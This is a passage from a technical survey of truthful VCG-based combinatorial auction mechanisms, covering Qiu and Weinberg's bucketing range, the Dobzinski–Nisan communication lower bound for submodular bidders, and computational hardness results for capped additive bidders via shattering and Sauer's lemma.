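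The many-partitions method for general valuations avoids this problem by selling large chunks of items, but each partition has only about γ chunks, so at most about γ bidders can win. If m bidders each want a different item, the approximation ratio is of order m/γ. A mechanism for subadditive bidders needs a range that uses sets that are easy to evaluate and allows many winners.

### One bucket for each bidder

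Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism first divides the items into t = ½√(m/γ) buckets of about 2√(mγ) items each. The designer draws up a list of m such bucketings before the auction. For every bucket she also lists many partitions into chunks, the number of chunks being of order γ. Besides the allocations that give everything to one bidder, the range contains every allocation that the auctioneer can produce in this way:

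1. Choose one bucketing from the list.
2. Assign each bidder to one of its buckets.
3. In each bucket, choose a listed partition and divide its chunks among the bidders assigned there.

Qiu and Weinberg illustrate the range with eight items, four bidders and two bucketings:

| Bucketing | Bucket | Possible chunks |
|---|---|---|
| First | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or {1, 3} and {2, 4} |
| First | {5, 6, 7, 8} | {5, 6} and {7, 8}, or {5, 7} and {6, 8} |
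| Second | {1, 3, 5, 7} | {1, 3} and {5, 7}, or {1, 5} and {3, 7} |
| Second | {2, 4, 6, 8} | {2, 4} and {6, 8}, or {2, 6} and {4, 8} |

Suppose the auctioneer chooses the first bucketing and assigns bidder 1 to the first bucket and the other three bidders to the second. Bidder 1 can then receive {1, 2, 3, 4}, while bidder 2 receives {5, 7}, bidder 4 receives {6, 8} and bidder 3 receives nothing. But no choice allows bidder 1 to receive {1, 2, 5, 6} while bidder 2 receives {3, 4} and bidder 3 receives {7, 8}. All three sets consist of chunks from the first bucketing, but bidder 1 would be taking chunks from both buckets.

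This restriction saves communication because each bidder has to value fewer sets. In the example, she has to value 17 sets, including the complete set, but there would be 53 if she could combine chunks from both buckets of a bucketing. In general, a bidder can receive 2^O(γ) different sets within one bucket, and choosing among m bucketings and t buckets still leaves 2^O(γ) sets in total. If she could take a set from every bucket at once, the possibilities would multiply across the t buckets, so the exponent would grow by a factor of t, from order γ to order √(mγ). Even the smallest budgets would then require exponential communication.

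### Why one bucket is enough

The proof again separates bidders by how many items they receive in an optimal allocation, this time with a threshold of 2√(mγ). Fewer than t bidders can receive more than this, and giving all the items to whichever of them values the full set most achieves at least 1/t of their combined value in the optimal allocation.

The remaining bidders can be split into at most t groups, each holding at most 4√(mγ) items in total. We fill one group at a time, starting a new one when the next bidder would take the current group over the limit. Each group closed this way holds more than 2√(mγ) items, so t of them would hold more than m items.

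Suppose now that under some bucketing on the list, every bucket contains only order γ of each group's items. Number the groups and the buckets from 1 to t and consider t rounds. In the first round, each group goes to the bucket with its own number. In each later round it moves to the next bucket, returning to the first after the last. By the end, each group has visited every bucket once, so each bidder has had access to every item of her optimal share exactly once. By subadditivity, the values of the parts she could take in the separate rounds add up to at least the value of the whole share. In the best round, the bidders can therefore get at least 1/t of their combined optimal welfare.

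In that round, each group needs only on the order of γ particular items from its bucket. If the number of chunks is a large enough multiple of γ, one of the bucket's listed partitions separates these items, so the bidders can receive all of them. For either class of bidders, the range therefore contains an allocation worth at least 1/t of that class's contribution to the optimum. One of the classes contributes at least half the optimum, so the ratio is at most 2t = √(m/γ).

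A random bucketing usually spreads each group's items evenly enough. On average, about 8γ of a group's items fall into a given bucket, and because γ is at least of order log m, large deviations are rare. For any fixed set of groups, a random bucketing fails with probability at most 1/m, so m independent ones all fail with probability at most m^(−m). There are fewer than m^m ways to divide the items into groups, so some list of m bucketings includes at least one that works for each division.

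The communication is 2^O(γ), so rescaling γ by a constant gives a ratio of order √(m/γ) with at most 2^γ communication. With polynomial communication, the ratio is of order √(m/log m). This improves on Dobzinski and colleagues' mechanism by a factor of order √(log m), but only for enormous auctions. With 1,024 items and γ = 10, there are five buckets, and a full group has about 80 items in each. Separating 80 items takes at least 80 chunks, so a bidder would face 2^80 questions about a single partition, which counts as polynomial because it equals m⁸. For the same auction, the matching mechanism guarantees a ratio of 32 with 1,025 questions per bidder.

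Once the bidders have answered, the auctioneer still has to choose among tⁿ possible assignments of bidders to buckets. Qiu and Weinberg avoid this search by restricting the range further. Before the auction, the designer draws polynomially many assignments at random and adds the t rotations of each. A random assignment may overload a bucket with bidders whose optimal shares are too large in total. However, each bucket has a constant probability of not being overloaded, so on average the bidders in buckets that are not overloaded account for a constant fraction of the welfare at stake. A long enough list contains a good assignment for every possible profile of valuations, and the ratio worsens only by a constant factor. The auctioneer can then solve each bucket separately with a table, in time 2^O(γ) overall. As with randomly drawn partitions, an unlucky draw does not affect truthfulness.

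### What honest bidders could achieve

If bidders are honest, polynomial communication is enough to reach a ratio of 2 for subadditive valuations and about 1.58 for XOS or submodular ones. Part of the gap between these ratios and those of the mechanisms above comes from the type of query the auctioneer uses. The mechanisms above use only value queries, which limit the ratio to order √(m/log m) for subadditive or XOS valuations even when bidders are honest. *Uniform Welfare Guarantees Under Identical Subadditive Valuations* (2020) points out that Feige's algorithm, which achieves the ratio of 2, needs demand queries.

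This explanation fails for submodular bidders. Jan Vondrák's algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of about 1.58 using only value queries, but Qiu and Weinberg cite a proof that deterministic truthful mechanisms using value queries cannot achieve a ratio better than order √(m/log m).

A simple algorithm for XOS bidders, also by Dobzinski and colleagues, achieves a constant-factor approximation when truthfulness is not required. All prices start at 0, and the bidders arrive one at a time. Each gets her favourite set at the current prices, taking items from earlier bidders if necessary. Her value for this set comes from one of the additive valuations that make up her XOS valuation, and the new price of each item in the set is its value in that additive valuation.

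Let P be the sum of the final prices. The items that a bidder still holds at the end are worth at least their final prices to her, so the welfare is at least P. Whenever a bidder takes a set, the sum of the prices rises by her gain, which is the value of the set minus its cost at the old prices. This gain is at least what she would get by taking her share of an optimal allocation at those prices. Since prices never fall, the rise is at least the value of that share minus its final price. Summing over all bidders gives P ≥ optimum − P, so the approximation ratio is at most 2.

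In their example there are five items, A to E, and three bidders, here called Red, Green and Blue:

| | Valuation |
|---|---|
| Red | A, B and C at 1 each, or C alone at 2 |
| Green | A and B at 1 each and C at 9, or D and E at 2 each |
| Blue | C at 10, D at 1 and E at 2 |

Red takes A, B and C. Green takes C from Red and raises its price to 9, and Blue then takes C, D and E. The final welfare is 2 + 13 = 15. The optimum is 16, with A and B going to Red, D and E to Green, and C to Blue.

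VCG payments would not make this algorithm truthful. If Green hides its interest in A, B and C, it takes D and E and raises their prices to 2 each. Blue can no longer gain from either item and takes C, so the algorithm finds the optimum. Green's utility and the welfare both rise by 1.

Honest bidders also allow better approximations in some auctions with complements. Qiu and colleagues consider what happens when single-minded bidders join subadditive ones. If everyone is honest, the auctioneer can find the best allocation for the single-minded bidders and a 2-approximation for the others, then keep the better of the two, which achieves a ratio of 3. But they note that for VCG-based mechanisms, even a mixture of submodular and single-minded bidders is as hard as general valuations, for which the best ratio is of order m/log m.

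As of October 2026, the best known ratio of any deterministic truthful mechanism for subadditive, XOS or submodular bidders is still of order √(m/log m), according to Qiu. The gap might exist only because nobody has found the right range. When the best known ratio was of order √m, Dobzinski and Nisan asked how well any range could approximate the optimum without exponential communication.

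## The Dobzinski–Nisan lower bound for submodular bidders

In *Limitations of VCG-based mechanisms*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2007) proved that a maximal-in-range mechanism for submodular bidders that uses subexponential communication has an approximation ratio of at least order min(n, m^(1/6)), whatever its range. Subexponential here means at most e^(m^c) bits for a certain constant c > 0, which is far more than any polynomial. Qiu and Weinberg credit the paper with the first lower bound for maximal-in-range mechanisms with submodular bidders. The proof first circulated in 2006, and a journal version appeared in 2011.

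Auctioning all the items as a single bundle achieves a ratio of n. The theorem therefore implies that, with up to m^(1/6) bidders, this simple mechanism is as good as any range that can be optimised over efficiently, up to a constant factor. The proof also shows that, once m is large enough, no such range can improve on n by more than one per cent. With two bidders, for example, the ratio stays close to 2, although an algorithm could achieve 4/3 if submodular bidders reported their valuations honestly. The limit also applies to XOS and subadditive bidders, since both classes contain the submodular valuations.

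### Why the number of allocations is the wrong measure

The lower bound holds because a small range lacks good allocations for some bidders, and a large range takes too much communication to search. To make this precise, we need a measure of a range's size, and counting its allocations does not work.

If a range contains only the n allocations in which one bidder gets everything, adding every allocation that gives some of the items to one bidder and nothing to anyone else enlarges it to about n · 2^m allocations. The mechanism becomes no better and no harder to run. Extra items never reduce a set's value, so no new allocation is better than giving the same bidder everything, and the auctioneer still needs only n value queries. Dobzinski and Nisan call such allocations degenerate.

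Dobzinski and Nisan replace the count with two measures, the cover number and the intersection number. A range with a small cover number has a bad approximation ratio, and bidders need a lot of communication to search a range with a large intersection number. The main step of the proof shows that, when there are few bidders, a range with a large cover number also has a large intersection number.

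### The cover number

One allocation covers another if it gives every bidder at least the items that she gets in the other. The cover number of a range R is the smallest number of allocations, whether or not they belong to R, needed to cover every allocation in R. The padded range above still has a cover number of n, because the n original allocations cover all the others.

Dobzinski and Nisan construct a random auction to show that a small cover number leads to a ratio of order n. For each item, they pick one of the n bidders at random, who values the item at 1 while everyone else values it at 0. These valuations are additive, and therefore submodular. The optimal allocation gives each item to the bidder who values it at 1, for a welfare of m.

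Any allocation fixed before the random choices are made gives each item it hands out to the right bidder with probability 1/n, so its expected welfare is at most m/n. The choices for different items are independent, so by the Chernoff bound, the probability that the welfare exceeds (1 + δ)m/n is at most e^(−cm/n), where the constant c > 0 depends only on δ.

If the cover number of R is below e^(cm/n), the probabilities that each covering allocation has welfare above (1 + δ)m/n add up to less than 1, so for some outcome of the random choices none of them does. For every allocation in R, a single covering allocation gives each bidder all the items she gets in it, so no allocation in R has welfare above (1 + δ)m/n either. The optimal welfare is m, so the approximation ratio is at least n/(1 + δ).

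With a million items and ten bidders, for example, a fixed allocation has welfare of at most about 100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 300. Its probability of reaching 110,000 is below one in 10^234. A range that guarantees a ratio of 9 must therefore have a cover number above 10^234.

These auctions would be easy if the auctioneer knew that the valuations were additive, because she could sell each item separately in a Vickrey auction. But a range that includes every outcome of those separate auctions includes every way of assigning all the items to bidders. For general submodular bidders, finding the best allocation in that range is the problem the designer wanted to avoid.

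### The intersection number

A family of allocations from the range is intersecting for two bidders, Red and Green, if, for any two different allocations D and D′ in the family, Red's share in D has an item in common with Green's share in D′. No allocation can then give Red her share from D and Green his share from D′. The family is regular if each bidder gets the same number of items in all of its allocations, though this number may differ between bidders. The intersection number of a range is the size of the largest regular intersecting family it contains, over all choices of the two bidders.

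With four items, these three allocations form a regular intersecting family:

| Allocation | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c, d |
| 2 | a, c | b, d |
| 3 | a, d | b, c |

If Red asks for her share in allocation 1 and Green for his share in allocation 2, both want b. The other five mismatches cause similar conflicts. The family is still intersecting if we add the three allocations in which Red and Green swap shares.

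More generally, all the ways to split m items equally between two bidders, Red and Green, form an intersecting family. If Red's share in one split has no item in common with Green's share in another, then Red's share is the same in both, so the two splits are identical. With 30 items there are about 155 million equal splits, and the number grows exponentially with m.

### A hard problem for two people

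A large intersection number forces the bidders to exchange many bits because it allows them to solve the set disjointness problem. In this problem, Alice and Bob each hold a string of d bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 at the same position. If each string marks the members of a set, the question is whether the two sets are disjoint. Alice could send Bob all d bits, and no method does much better.

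Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, proves that every deterministic protocol needs at least d bits. The argument is the same as the one above for identical items, applied to the 2^d inputs in which Bob's string flips every bit of Alice's. None of these inputs has a shared 1, but if any two of them swap Bob's strings, at least one of the resulting inputs has a shared 1. Each of the 2^d inputs therefore needs its own sequence of messages.

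In 1992 Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and separately Razborov, proved that the number of bits must be proportional to d even if Alice and Bob may flip coins and give a wrong answer a third of the time. Roughgarden recommends this as the one result to remember from the field, because many other lower bounds follow from it.

### Turning bit strings into submodular bidders

Suppose a range R contains a regular intersecting family of d allocations, D¹ to D^d, in which Red always gets s items and Green always gets t. Alice and Bob can then use the auction to compare their d-bit strings. Alice plays Red. Bob plays Green and the other bidders, and the others value everything at 0. Red wants her share of D^k if Alice's k-th bit is 1, and Green wants his if Bob's k-th bit is 1.

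Red's value for a set S of items is

- |S|, if S has fewer than s items,
- s, if S contains a set that she wants, and
- s − 2^(−(|S|−s+1)) otherwise.

A set of s items that she does not want is therefore worth s − 1/2 to her. If she gets one more item and the set still contains nothing she wants, it is worth s − 1/4, and so on. Green's valuation has the same form, with t in place of s.

This valuation is submodular because an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Each of Red's first s − 1 items adds 1, which leaves her 1 short of her maximum value, s. Each further item either halves this shortfall or, by completing a set that she wants, removes it. If the shortfall is x, the next item therefore adds at least x/2 and leaves at most x/2 for later items to add.

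The total welfare can reach s + t only if Alice's and Bob's strings share a 1. To reach it, Red and Green must each receive a set they want, say Red's share in the k-th allocation and Green's share in the l-th. If k and l were different, these shares would have an item in common, which Red and Green cannot both receive. So k = l, and both strings have a 1 at position k. Conversely, if both strings have a 1 at position k, the k-th allocation achieves s + t. This allocation belongs to R, so a maximal-in-range mechanism will find it or an equally good one.

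In the example with four items, suppose Alice's string is 110 and Bob's is 011. Red wants {a, b} or {a, c}, and Green wants {b, d} or {b, c}. The second allocation, which gives Red {a, c} and Green {b, d}, satisfies both, for a welfare of 4. If Bob's string is 001 instead, Green wants only {b, c}, which overlaps both sets Red wants, so the best possible welfare is 3.5.

Alice and Bob can therefore solve set disjointness by running the mechanism and telling each other whether Red and Green reached their maximum values. This adds only two bits, so the mechanism itself must use a number of bits at least proportional to d.

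Regularity ensures that all the sets a bidder wants have the same size, so the valuation can treat all smaller sets alike. The repeated halving is needed because R may also contain allocations outside the family. If any s + 1 items were worth the full s to Red, and any t + 1 items the full t to Green, an allocation that gave both of them extra items could reach s + t regardless of the strings.

The argument uses only the amount of welfare, so the bound extends to every truthful VCG-based mechanism. Dobzinski and Nisan also state the bound for nondeterministic protocols, in which someone who knows all the valuations supplies a proof and the bidders only check it. That person could prove that a shared 1 exists by giving its position, which takes few bits, but proving that none exists still takes about d bits. In the auction, the step that takes the most communication is therefore checking that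 no allocation in the range has higher welfare.

### From a large cover number to a large intersection number

The two measures can differ greatly when there are many bidders. Suppose there are as many bidders as items, and the range contains every way to give each bidder one item. A covering allocation must give each bidder exactly one item, so it covers only itself. The cover number is therefore m!, the number of such allocations, but the intersection number is only 2. In an intersecting family, Red's item in each allocation would have to be Green's item in every other allocation. With three allocations, Red and Green would need the same item in a single allocation. This range is also easy to search, since finding its best allocation is a matching problem.

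With few bidders, the measures are linked. Let d be the intersection number of R. For any whole number w between 1 and m, the natural logarithm of the cover number is at most of order

(nm/w) · ln(4d) + n²w · ln m.

The proof considers one regular group of allocations at a time. There are at most (m + 1)^n such groups, one for each list of share sizes. The proof discards allocations from the group until the remaining ones are easy to cover, while keeping a reasonable fraction of the group. For each bidder i, it tracks a territory Tᵢ, a set of items that contains i's share in every remaining allocation. Each territory starts as the set of all m items.

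An allocation is aligned from i to j if i's share contains at most w items of j's territory. The procedure looks for two bidders i and j such that at least one surviving allocation is not aligned from i to j and at least one is not aligned from j to i. It then takes one of two steps.

*Alignment.* If at least half of the surviving allocations are aligned in one direction or the other, we keep those aligned in the more common direction and discard the rest. This leaves at least a quarter of the allocations that had survived so far. Territories never grow, so aligned allocations stay aligned and the pair needs no further steps.

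*Shrinkage.* Otherwise, more than half of the surviving allocations are aligned in neither direction. Among these, choose an intersecting family for i and j that is as large as possible, in the sense that adding any other allocation would spoil it. This family has at most d members. For every allocation S in this unaligned half, there is then a member D such that

- j's share in S avoids i's share in D, or
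- i's share in S avoids j's share in D.

If S is a member, we can take D = S, since two bidders' shares in the same allocation never overlap. There are at most d choices of D and two possibilities for each, so some combination applies to at least 1/(2d) of the unaligned half. We keep these allocations, which make up at least 1/(4d) of those that had survived so far.

Suppose the combination is that j's share avoids i's share in D. None of the remaining allocations gives j any item from i's share in D, so we can remove all those items from j's territory. Because D was not aligned from i to j, this removes more than w items. In the other case, i's territory shrinks by more than w items in the same way.

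The procedure cannot go on for long. Each pair of bidders needs at most one alignment step, so there are fewer than n² of these. The territories contain nm items in total at the start, counting an item once for each territory that includes it, so there are at most nm/w shrinkage steps. The fraction of allocations that survives is therefore at least

4^(−n²) · (4d)^(−nm/w).

At the end, for every pair of bidders, all the surviving allocations are aligned in at least one direction. Bidder i's core is her territory minus the territory of every bidder j for which these allocations are aligned from i to j. No two cores overlap. Each alignment allows at most w exceptions, so in any surviving allocation, fewer than nw items of a bidder's share lie outside her core.

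Each possible list of exceptions determines one covering allocation, which gives every bidder her core and her own exceptions, minus the items that are exceptions for someone else. There are at most about m^(nw) ways to choose one bidder's exceptions, and so at most about m^(n²w) ways to choose everyone's. The survivors' cover number is therefore bounded by this last quantity.

The next step is to set the survivors aside and repeat the procedure on the allocations it discarded. Each run covers at least the same fraction of the remaining allocations, so the number of runs needed is roughly the inverse of that fraction, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of allocations in the group. Adding up the covering allocations over all runs and groups gives the bound on the cover number.

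### Choosing the number of bidders

The theorem now follows from comparing the two bounds on the cover number. Suppose a range achieves a ratio noticeably below n, say below n/1.01. By the argument with random additive valuations, the logarithm of its cover number must be at least of order m/n. The designer's range is fixed, but the number w in the proof is ours to choose. Let it be a small constant times m/(n³ ln m). Then the term n²w · ln m accounts for at most half of the required amount, and the term (nm/w) · ln(4d) has to supply the rest. This is possible only if ln(4d) is at least of order w/n², which is of order

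m/(n⁵ ln m).

With n = m^(1/6) bidders, this is of order m^(1/6)/ln m, so the intersection number d and the communication are both exponential in a power of m. With fewer bidders, the bound on d is higher, and the ratio is of order n. With more bidders, having all but m^(1/6) of them value everything at 0 gives a ratio of order m^(1/6).

Dobzinski and Nisan set w to a fixed power of m, which is enough for the theorem, and remark that they can push the exponent 1/6 as close to 1/5 as they like. The argument stops there because m/(n⁵ ln m) tends to 0 if n grows faster than m^(1/5), and then no longer implies anything about communication. The exponent 1/5 thus comes from the method of proof, since no known mechanism matches it.

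The result is also asymptotic. With a million items and ten bidders, n is exactly m^(1/6), but the expression is below 1, so it gives no useful bound on communication in an auction of that size.

Dobzinski and Nisan note that the bound also covers weighted and randomised VCG-based mechanisms. Randomising the protocol does not help, because the lower bound for set disjointness also holds for randomised protocols. Drawing the range at random from a collection of easily searched ranges does not help either. The random additive auctions do not depend on the range, so each of these ranges does badly on average over them, and so does any mixture.

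### Truthfulness after the theorem

When Dobzinski and Nisan surveyed the field in 2006, every known lower bound for combinatorial auctions applied equally to algorithms for honest bidders. Researchers suspected that truthfulness made good approximations harder to achieve, but nobody had proved it for submodular bidders, even for a single type of payment. The theorem proved it for VCG payments. It showed that the approximation ratio of truthful VCG-based mechanisms must grow at least as fast as a power of m, while algorithms for honest submodular bidders already achieved a constant ratio.

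Dobzinski and Nisan stressed the importance of this limit because, apart from VCG payments, they knew of only a few ways to make a deterministic mechanism truthful, nearly all of them for bidders whose private information is a single number. Two years later, in *VC v. VCG* (2009), Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues still described VCG as the only known universal technique for deterministic mechanisms. They mention only one leading deterministic mechanism for combinatorial auctions that did not use VCG, an algorithm for sellers who have many copies of each item.

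The bound applies only to VCG-based mechanisms, not to all truthful ones. By 2006 there was a randomised truthful mechanism, not VCG-based, with a ratio of order log² m for submodular bidders, which is much smaller than m^(1/6) when m is large. A deterministic truthful mechanism with a constant ratio for submodular bidders would also have to give up VCG payments.

For VCG-based mechanisms, the theorem left a gap between its lower bound of m^(1/6) and the ratio of order √m that the matching mechanism achieves. Daniely, Schapira and Shahaf (2014), in *Inapproximability of Truthful Mechanisms via Generalizations of the VC Dimension*, raised the lower bound to nearly m^(1/3), and Qiu and Weinberg later raised it to nearly √m.

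Dobzinski and Nisan regarded general valuations as the main open problem. They believed that no deterministic truthful mechanism, with or without VCG payments, could do much better than the ratio of order m/√log m that bundling achieves. They were right about VCG-based mechanisms, but the rest of their conjecture remains open. Daniely and colleagues' table of known results has a question mark for the class of all deterministic truthful mechanisms, for both general and submodular valuations, when complexity is measured by communication. As of October 2026, according to Qiu, researchers have separated deterministic truthful mechanisms from algorithms for honest bidders only in restricted settings.

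Mossel and colleagues raised a different objection, about the bidders in the proof. Red's valuation depends on a list of wanted sets that may be exponentially long, and no real bidder could write down or remember such a list. If every valuation has a short description, the bidders can send these descriptions to the auctioneer, and the theorem no longer rules out a good range. The auctioneer must still find the best allocation in that range, so any limit for such bidders has to come from the difficulty of the computation.

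## Bidders with additive values up to a spending cap

Among the simplest bidders whose valuations are short to write down but hard to optimise are those who have a value for each item and a limit on the total. If bidder i values item j at vᵢⱼ and has cap Cᵢ, a set S is worth

vᵢ(S) = min(Σ vᵢⱼ over the items j in S, Cᵢ).

Someone might value a laptop at 600 and a phone at 400, but never pay more than 800 for both. These capped additive valuations are submodular, because each item adds either its full value or the amount left under the cap, whichever is smaller. A bidder can report her whole valuation with m + 1 numbers, one for each of the m items and one for the cap, so little communication is needed and the only obstacle is running time.

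Without caps, the auctioneer gives each item to the bidder who values it most. Buchfuhrer (2011), in *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects*, puts the cost at order mn steps. With caps, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan proved that finding the best allocation is NP-hard even for two bidders. The reason is a link to the Subset Sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers a₁, …, aₖ add up to exactly K. In Buchfuhrer and Umans' version of the reduction, each number becomes an item. Green values item j at aⱼ and has a cap too high to matter. Red values it at 2aⱼ and has a cap of 2K. Let A be the sum of all the numbers and s the sum of those whose items go to Red. If Green gets the rest, the welfare is

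(A − s) + min(2s, 2K) = A + K − |s − K|.

The welfare reaches A + K only if Red's numbers add up to the target K. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and a target of 12, Red gets 3 and 9 and the welfare is 37. With a target of 10, the closest sums are 9 and 11, so the best welfare is 34 instead of 35.

If bidders report their values honestly, the problem has a fully polynomial approximation scheme for any fixed number of bidders. But such a scheme does not help a maximal-in-range mechanism, which must optimise exactly over its range.

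### Shattered sets

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures the richness of a family of sets. A family shatters a set E if every subset of E is the intersection of E with some member of the family. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters.

On four items, the family made up of the empty set and the four single-item sets has VC dimension 1. It shatters each single item but no pair, since no member contains two items. Any sixth set must contain at least two items, say a and b, so adding it makes the family shatter {a, b} and raises the dimension to 2.

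Sauer's lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published separately in 1972, generalises the example. If a family of subsets of m items has more than

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k − 1)

members, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m, it shatters some set of k items. With four items, more than five members guarantee a shattered pair, and more than eleven a shattered triple.

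The lemma follows from the fact that a family shatters at least as many sets as it has members (counting the empty set). The proof of this fact is by induction. An item e splits the family into the members that contain it and those that do not. After e is deleted from the former, each of the two smaller families shatters at least as many sets as it has members, by induction. The original family shatters all these sets too. If both smaller families shatter the same set E, the original one also shatters E with e added, so it shatters at least as many sets as the two smaller families' counts combined. Only C(m, 0) + … + C(m, k − 1) sets have fewer than k items, so a family with more members than that must shatter a set of at least k items.

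In 2008 Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer used the lemma to find limits for public projects, where the mechanism chooses one set of items for everybody to share. An auction divides the items among several bidders, possibly with some left over, so it needs a different definition of shattering. As with the many-partitions mechanism, a set of items is shattered if the range includes every way of dividing it among a given group of bidders, whatever happens to the other items.

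A very large range may shatter nothing under this definition. Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg (2009) point out in *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* that the 2^m allocations in which only one particular bidder receives anything do not shatter even one item between two bidders. When there are many bidders, this can happen even if every allocation sells all the items. For example, a range that divides all the items in every possible way among the first n − 1 bidders has (n − 1)^m allocations but shatters no item among all n.

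### From a good ratio to a hard problem

Mossel and colleagues applied shattering to auctions with two bidders, Red and Green. Their argument is simplest when the seller must sell every item. Green then gets whatever Red does not, so the range is a family of sets of items that Red can receive, and Sauer's lemma applies directly. Dobzinski and Nisan's random additive auctions, in which only one randomly chosen bidder wants each item, show that a ratio below 2 requires exponentially many allocations in the range. By the lemma, the range then shatters a set E of items whose size is at least some fixed power of m.

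Take any auction with |E| items and two capped additive bidders. Identify its items with those in E, and let both bidders value the remaining m − |E| items at 0. The range contains every division of E, so the mechanism finds an exact optimum of the small auction. Since m is at most a power of |E|, a polynomial-time mechanism would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Running this reduction requires knowing E, and the lemma proves that E exists without giving a fast way to find it. However, E depends only on the range and on m, so the same list of items works for all inputs of a given size. The reduction therefore shows that NP would be contained in P/poly, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits, with one circuit for each input length and no requirement that an algorithm can construct them. All the limits below depend on the conjecture that NP-complete problems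 have no such circuits, which Dughmi and colleagues describe as commonly held. If valuations can include caps on groups of items as well as an overall cap, and every item must be sold, Mossel and colleagues use a randomised version of Sauer's lemma and need only the weaker assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

Most auctions let the seller keep items, and the proof then needs not just a large range but many allocations that give the same items to different bidders. Mossel and colleagues obtain these allocations whenever the mechanism always achieves at least a fraction 3/4 + ε of the optimum (any ratio below 4/3). They start from exponentially many complete divisions of the items, any two of which differ on about half the items or more. Each division defines an auction in which every item is worth 1 to its recipient and 0 to the other bidder.

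Let T and T′ be two of these divisions, and suppose for simplicity that they differ on exactly m/2 items. The mechanism chooses an allocation A for T that agrees with T on at least (3/4 + ε)m items. T and T′ coincide on only m/2 items, so A agrees with T on at least (1/4 + ε)m of the items where T and T′ differ. Likewise, the allocation A′ chosen for T′ agrees with T′ on at least (1/4 + ε)m of those items. Since T and T′ differ on only m/2 items, there are at least 2εm of them on which A agrees with T and A′ agrees with T′, so A and A′ give these items to different bidders.

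The range therefore contains exponentially many allocations such that any two assign at least a fraction c of the items to opposite bidders, for some constant c > 0. If there are N of these allocations, we can group them into N/2 pairs. Some item e goes to opposite bidders in at least a fraction c of the pairs, so at least cN/2 allocations give e to Red and at least cN/2 give it to Green. As in the proof of Sauer's lemma, the whole collection shatters at least as many sets as these two parts do in total, counting a set twice if both parts shatter it. Within each part e always goes to the same bidder, so any two allocations still differ on as many of the other items as before, and we can repeat the argument. Each repetition doubles the guaranteed number of shattered sets and leaves collections at least c/2 times as large. This gives at least N^α shattered sets for some constant α > 0. Since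 N is exponential in m, so is N^α, and some of these sets must contain at least m^β items for some constant β > 0.

Unless NP is contained in P/poly, no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism for two capped additive bidders can achieve a ratio below 4/3, or below 2 if it must sell every item. The technique behind this result also rules out ratios below 2n/(n + 1) for any fixed number n of bidders. This bound is 1.5 for three bidders and never reaches 2. Mossel and colleagues conjectured that no such mechanism can achieve a ratio below 2 for two bidders even when items may stay unsold, and that no constant ratio is possible as the number of bidders grows.

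### One bidder against everyone else

Buchfuhrer and Umans proved both conjectures within months. With many bidders, a good ratio does not guarantee that the range shatters a large set of items among a large group of bidders, although such a set would be natural to look for. Daniely and colleagues later described a range that has ratio 2 for subadditive bidders but shatters no such set. For each item, the designer splits the bidders at random into two teams of equal size. The range contains every allocation that gives each item to a member of its first team, and every allocation that gives each item to a member of its second team. By subadditivity, one of these two options lets the bidders keep items worth at least half the welfare of a given optimal allocation. But if a group of bidders includes members of both teams for each of two items, no allocation in the range gives one item to a member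 of its first team and the other to a member of its second team. With suitable teams, the range shatters no set of 8 ln n or more items among more than 24 ln m bidders.

Buchfuhrer and Umans instead look for items that allocations in the range split in every possible way between one bidder and everyone else, without controlling who among the others gets what. They first find a set of items that are always all sold under the range's allocations, which divide them among the bidders in many different ways.

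Suppose a mechanism has a ratio of n/(1 + 2ε). Draw one of the random additive auctions with n bidders. Some allocation in the range gives at least (1 + 2ε)m/n items to the bidders who want them. Now draw a random set of s = εm/n items. The probability that all of them are among these correctly placed items is more than

((1 + ε)/n)^s,

because even after s − 1 successful draws, the share of correctly placed items among those left is still above (1 + ε)/n. For at least one fixed set S of s items, the range therefore contains an allocation that places all of S correctly with at least this probability over the random auction. Who wants the items in S can vary in n^s equally likely ways, so the range must divide S in more than (1 + ε)^s different ways, with nothing in S left unsold.

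To apply Sauer's lemma with more than two bidders, we describe each of these divisions as a set of pairs. If Red gets a and Blue gets b, the set contains (a, Red) and (b, Blue). There are ns = εm possible pairs. If n is at most m^η for some η below 1/2, and m is large, the lemma yields a shattered set of √(εm) pairs. One of the n bidders appears in at least √(εm)/n of these. Let E be the set of items in her pairs. For every subset of E, the range contains an allocation that gives her exactly that subset and gives the rest of E to other bidders. E has at least √ε · m^(1/2−η) items, which is still a power of m.

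This is enough to solve Subset Sum. The chosen bidder has Red's valuation from the example at the start, and all the others have Green's. Since the others agree on the value of each item and their caps never matter, the way items are divided among them does not affect the welfare. The mechanism therefore reaches a welfare of A + K exactly when some of the numbers add up to K.

Unless NP is contained in P/poly, no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism improves on a ratio of min(n, m^η) by a constant factor, for any η below 1/2. This covers auctions with more than m^η bidders because the extra bidders can value everything at 0. The matching mechanism achieves a ratio of min(n, 2√m), so the exponent in the bound cannot be raised above 1/2. Daniely and colleagues observe that this mechanism's range shatters no set of three items for any bidder, since a bidder gets at most one item or all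 of them. Improving on √m by a power of m requires a range that shatters many items for some bidder. The bound allows polynomial-time mechanisms only smaller improvements, such as a factor of log m.

These limits assume that the number of bidders, n, is at most polynomial in m. Buchfuhrer and Umans note that if n is at least on the order of the number of ways to partition the items into bundles, the auctioneer can find the exact optimum in time polynomial in n by trying every partition and matching its bundles to bidders. Ten items can be partitioned in 115,975 ways.

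The groups that had worked on the problem in 2009 combined their results in *Inapproximability for VCG-based combinatorial auctions* (Buchfuhrer, Dughmi and colleagues, 2010), which presents two techniques. Buchfuhrer and Umans' technique gives the best possible dependence on both n and m for deterministic mechanisms, while Dughmi and colleagues' technique gives the best dependence on n and also covers some randomised mechanisms.

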